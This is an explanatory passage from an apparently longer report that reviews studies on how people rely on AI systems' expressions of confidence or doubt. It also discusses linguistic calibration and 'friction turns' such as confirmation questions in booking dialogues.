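People tend to treat an answer that doesn't mention confidence as if it were confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of an AI system's answers to difficult questions about capital cities. The participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty such as "I'm certain it's", and also when it opened with a plain statement such as "The answer is". After expressions of doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. A customer would probably rely on "I've found a train for two people" in the same way, even if the system's confidence in the number of people is only 0.30.

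People can learn to use expressions of confidence that match accuracy. In an interactive version of the game, participants saw full answers over 50 rounds and got feedback after each one. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer themselves earned nothing. When the system expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

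Other groups saw five badly worded answers during the first 20 rounds, after which the wording always matched the answer:

| Five early answers | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but expressed with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Right but expressed with doubt | 66% | 98% |

Early underconfidence led to more mistakes at first, but people recovered completely. They did not recover completely after early overconfidence, and they also became slightly more likely to rely on answers that expressed doubt. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had about 25 people. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably overstates how well people use the confidence cues.

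### Expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 404 participants in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In one of these groups, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but".

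When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants' accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%. When it expressed doubt impersonally, accuracy rose to 67.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, because half of the AI answers were wrong.

An exploratory analysis looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. The rates below follow from the published accuracies. For the group without AI, they show how often people's own answers matched or contradicted the AI answers they hadn't seen.

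| Group and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No expressions of doubt | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, plain answer | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, plain answer | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 52.0% | 16.9% |
| No AI answers | 35.3% | 22.1% |

The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the wording did not indicate which ones were wrong. Expressing doubt still helped because half of the answers were wrong, and almost any extra caution helps with a system that inaccurate. People in the first-person group also searched the internet themselves more often when an answer expressed doubt (34% against 23%). This group was less willing to use the system in future, rating its intention at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the group that saw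 no doubt.

If the system were more accurate, expressing doubt at random would probably lower people's accuracy. First-person doubt raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected by 8.4 points, but it also raised the share of right answers they rejected by 3.0 points. If these effects were the same for every answer, doubt would improve accuracy only when the answer's chance of being right was below 8.4/(8.4 + 3.0), or 74%. For impersonal doubt, the limit would be 57%. These limits are rough because the estimates behind them are imprecise, but they show how a calibrated score can help, by letting the system express doubt only about the answers that need checking.

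The limit would be higher for a booking, because rejecting a right value usually leads only to another question. With the earlier penalties of 50 for a wrong booking and 1 for a question, first-person doubt would be worthwhile up to a confidence of 0.993. But a system that followed this rule would express doubt about almost everything, and customers would soon learn to ignore it. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that warnings work equally well however often they are repeated.

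### When better-placed trust doesn't improve decisions

People can learn when to trust a system and still not make better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an early test of displayed confidence scores, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction first and then chose whether to switch to the model's. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was correct for similar people, and these figures matched its accuracy well.

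With the message, people switched to the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Without the message, they switched about equally often at every level. Yet their final predictions were no more accurate with the message. At high confidence, people and the model mostly agreed already, so extra trust changed few decisions. At low confidence, the cases were difficult for people too, and their own predictions were no better than the model's.

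Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated matching a model's wording to its confidence. They kept only the responses in which a participant had, by chance, seen wording that fitted the model's confidence score. In those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

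Customers can more easily correct the system when it is unsure about their own plans, because fixing a wrong party size (bookpeople = 2) takes no expertise. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy likewise suggest that displaying confidence might improve decisions when the person and the model each have information the other lacks, though their experiment didn't show this.

People can also rely on a system too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI system was right about 76% of the time, but participants' accuracy reached only 49.8% after they saw its answers. If the system was that accurate on these questions, accepting every answer would have scored about 26 points higher. With explanations added, accuracy was 48.8%, even though participants' confidence had risen. The study was small, with about 27 participants judging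 by its test statistics. Participants who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting one. This is a good sign for bookings, where customers are usually sure of their own plans.

### Matching words to the chance of being right

Linguistic calibration means that the doubt or certainty in a system's wording matches the chance that its answer is right. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, built a chatbot that adjusts its wording in three steps:

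1. The chatbot, a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, answers a trivia question.
2. A separate classifier reads the chatbot's internal activations and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
3. The chatbot rewrites the answer with confident wording if the probability is above 0.375, and with doubtful wording otherwise, while trying to keep the content the same.

The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly because the chatbot expressed confidence far less often. On 3,793 test questions, confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, of which 28 were right. The chatbot answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, so doubt was nearly always appropriate. But its confident answers were still wrong 61% of the time, and participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on confident wording in nearly nine cases out of ten. The chatbot's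 wording became more informative, but it was still far from calibrated as people would read it.

Larger models had a similar problem in 2023. Zhou and colleagues tested nine GPT, LLaMA 2 and Claude models on multiple-choice questions with several kinds of prompt. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often than answers that expressed doubt (53% compared with 32%), but nearly half of the certain answers were wrong. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning or a level of certainty, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of confidence.

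Post-training may explain some of this reluctance. Zhou and colleagues tested the same kinds of phrase on an open reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In the human preference data behind such models, raters chose text expressing doubt slightly less often than plain text. Training only on such preferences may therefore remove the wording that would warn users about errors.

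Words can also match a model's internal confidence without matching its accuracy. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and writes "I'm fairly sure", its wording is faithful to its internal score, but it still misleads the user if such answers are right only 60% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) both concern this match between words and internal confidence. Measuring it requires a way to turn phrases into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a language model write the same answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal, and had people annotate the sentences. Human readings are a sensible basis for the scale because users have to interpret the phrases.

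### How a calibrated score can still mislead

People can misunderstand a score even when it is calibrated. Phrases that mix certainty and doubt are especially risky. In the capital-city experiment, some people relied on them and others didn't. Numbers avoid this ambiguity but can be misread in other ways. If the system reports 95% confidence for each of six booking details, a customer may think the whole booking is 95% likely to be right, when the figure is about 74% if errors are independent.

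People also differ in why they think a system expresses doubt. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen a system do so. Of these, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability or to seem more human. A customer who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal disclaimer has little reason to check the number of passengers.

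A confidence score that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular customer's requests. In the earlier MultiWOZ example, a constant confidence of 0.80 was about right on average but 11 points too high for hotels, so someone who only books hotels would see more errors than they would expect from the score.

Chance also affects what customers learn about a system's reliability, because each customer sees few outputs. Even if every booking with a confidence of 0.90 has a 90% chance of being right, 27% of customers will see at least one error in their first three bookings. Others will see none in their first twenty and may stop checking. The participants in the capital-city game learned from feedback after every answer, whereas a customer may discover a wrong booking only at the station, or never connect it with the wording of the chat. Microsoft's design guidance suggests first-person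 expressions of doubt but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so it recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

### The case for friction turns

A friction turn makes the user check something instead of only telling them how sure the system is. In *Better Slow than Sorry*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) define positive friction as deliberate moves that slow a conversation down for a long-term benefit. These include asking a question, pausing, revealing an assumption ("I assume you mean the center of town"), and giving more detail than the user requested, such as repeating every condition of a booking. They argue that conversations without such moves encourage people to accept outputs uncritically and leave wrong assumptions hidden.

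They tested three kinds of friction on MultiWOZ tasks, with GPT-4o mini playing the user. They also tested all three in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where an agent could talk to a simulated user during its task.

| Friction in the agent's instructions | Success, MultiWOZ | Success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Revealing assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Asking questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
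| Giving extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

On MultiWOZ, combining all three kinds of friction gave the best result. Conversations averaged 4.8 turns with or without friction, so the gain came from what the agent wrote rather than from extra turns. On the household tasks, the same combination did worse than no friction. İnan and colleagues suspect that talking used up too many of the agent's limited steps.

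These experiments measure whether the agent found the right place and gave the requested information, or completed the household task. They don't measure how often a person accepts a wrong output, so they are only indirect evidence about over-reliance. The paper also reports that friction increases user satisfaction, but its satisfaction experiment measured how accurately language models could infer satisfaction from existing conversations.

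The US defence research agency DARPA funded this work through its Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT) programme, which also supported Dey and colleagues. They conclude that their confirmation questions help prevent over-reliance. That conclusion also rests on a simulated user, so whether real customers would answer the questions accurately remains untested.

### The case against friction turns

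On MultiWOZ, giving extra detail had the largest effect of any single kind of friction, but it may work less well with people than with simulated users, which process the whole message every time. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A long restatement of the booking could therefore increase over-reliance in customers who only skim it. A short message containing the doubtful value, such as "Two passengers?", avoids this risk.

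People who are often asked to confirm bookings may also learn to say yes without reading the question. If 98% of bookings are right and the system asks about every one, 49 of every 50 questions are unnecessary, and a customer who always agrees will be right 98% of the time. If careful readers catch 90% of errors but half of all customers no longer read the question, confirmation catches only 45% of errors, and everyone still has to answer. These figures are invented, and the friction studies above did not measure how attention changes over repeated bookings. İnan and colleagues acknowledge that too much friction can frustrate users and make them disengage, and they suggest adapting the amount to each user.

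A system with a good confidence score can limit both problems by asking only about doubtful values. In the earlier calculation for an AUROC of 0.725, about one question in four concerned a real error, which gives customers more reason to read the questions. An open question such as "How many people are travelling?" helps more, because the customer can't answer it with an automatic yes.

When a system asks about only some details, customers may assume that the rest are right. This did not appear to happen in the medical experiment, where people who saw impersonal doubt on half of the answers accepted 67.2% of the wrong answers that had none, almost the same as the 67.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. But each person answered only eight questions, while a regular traveller would have months to learn that the system usually asks when something is wrong.
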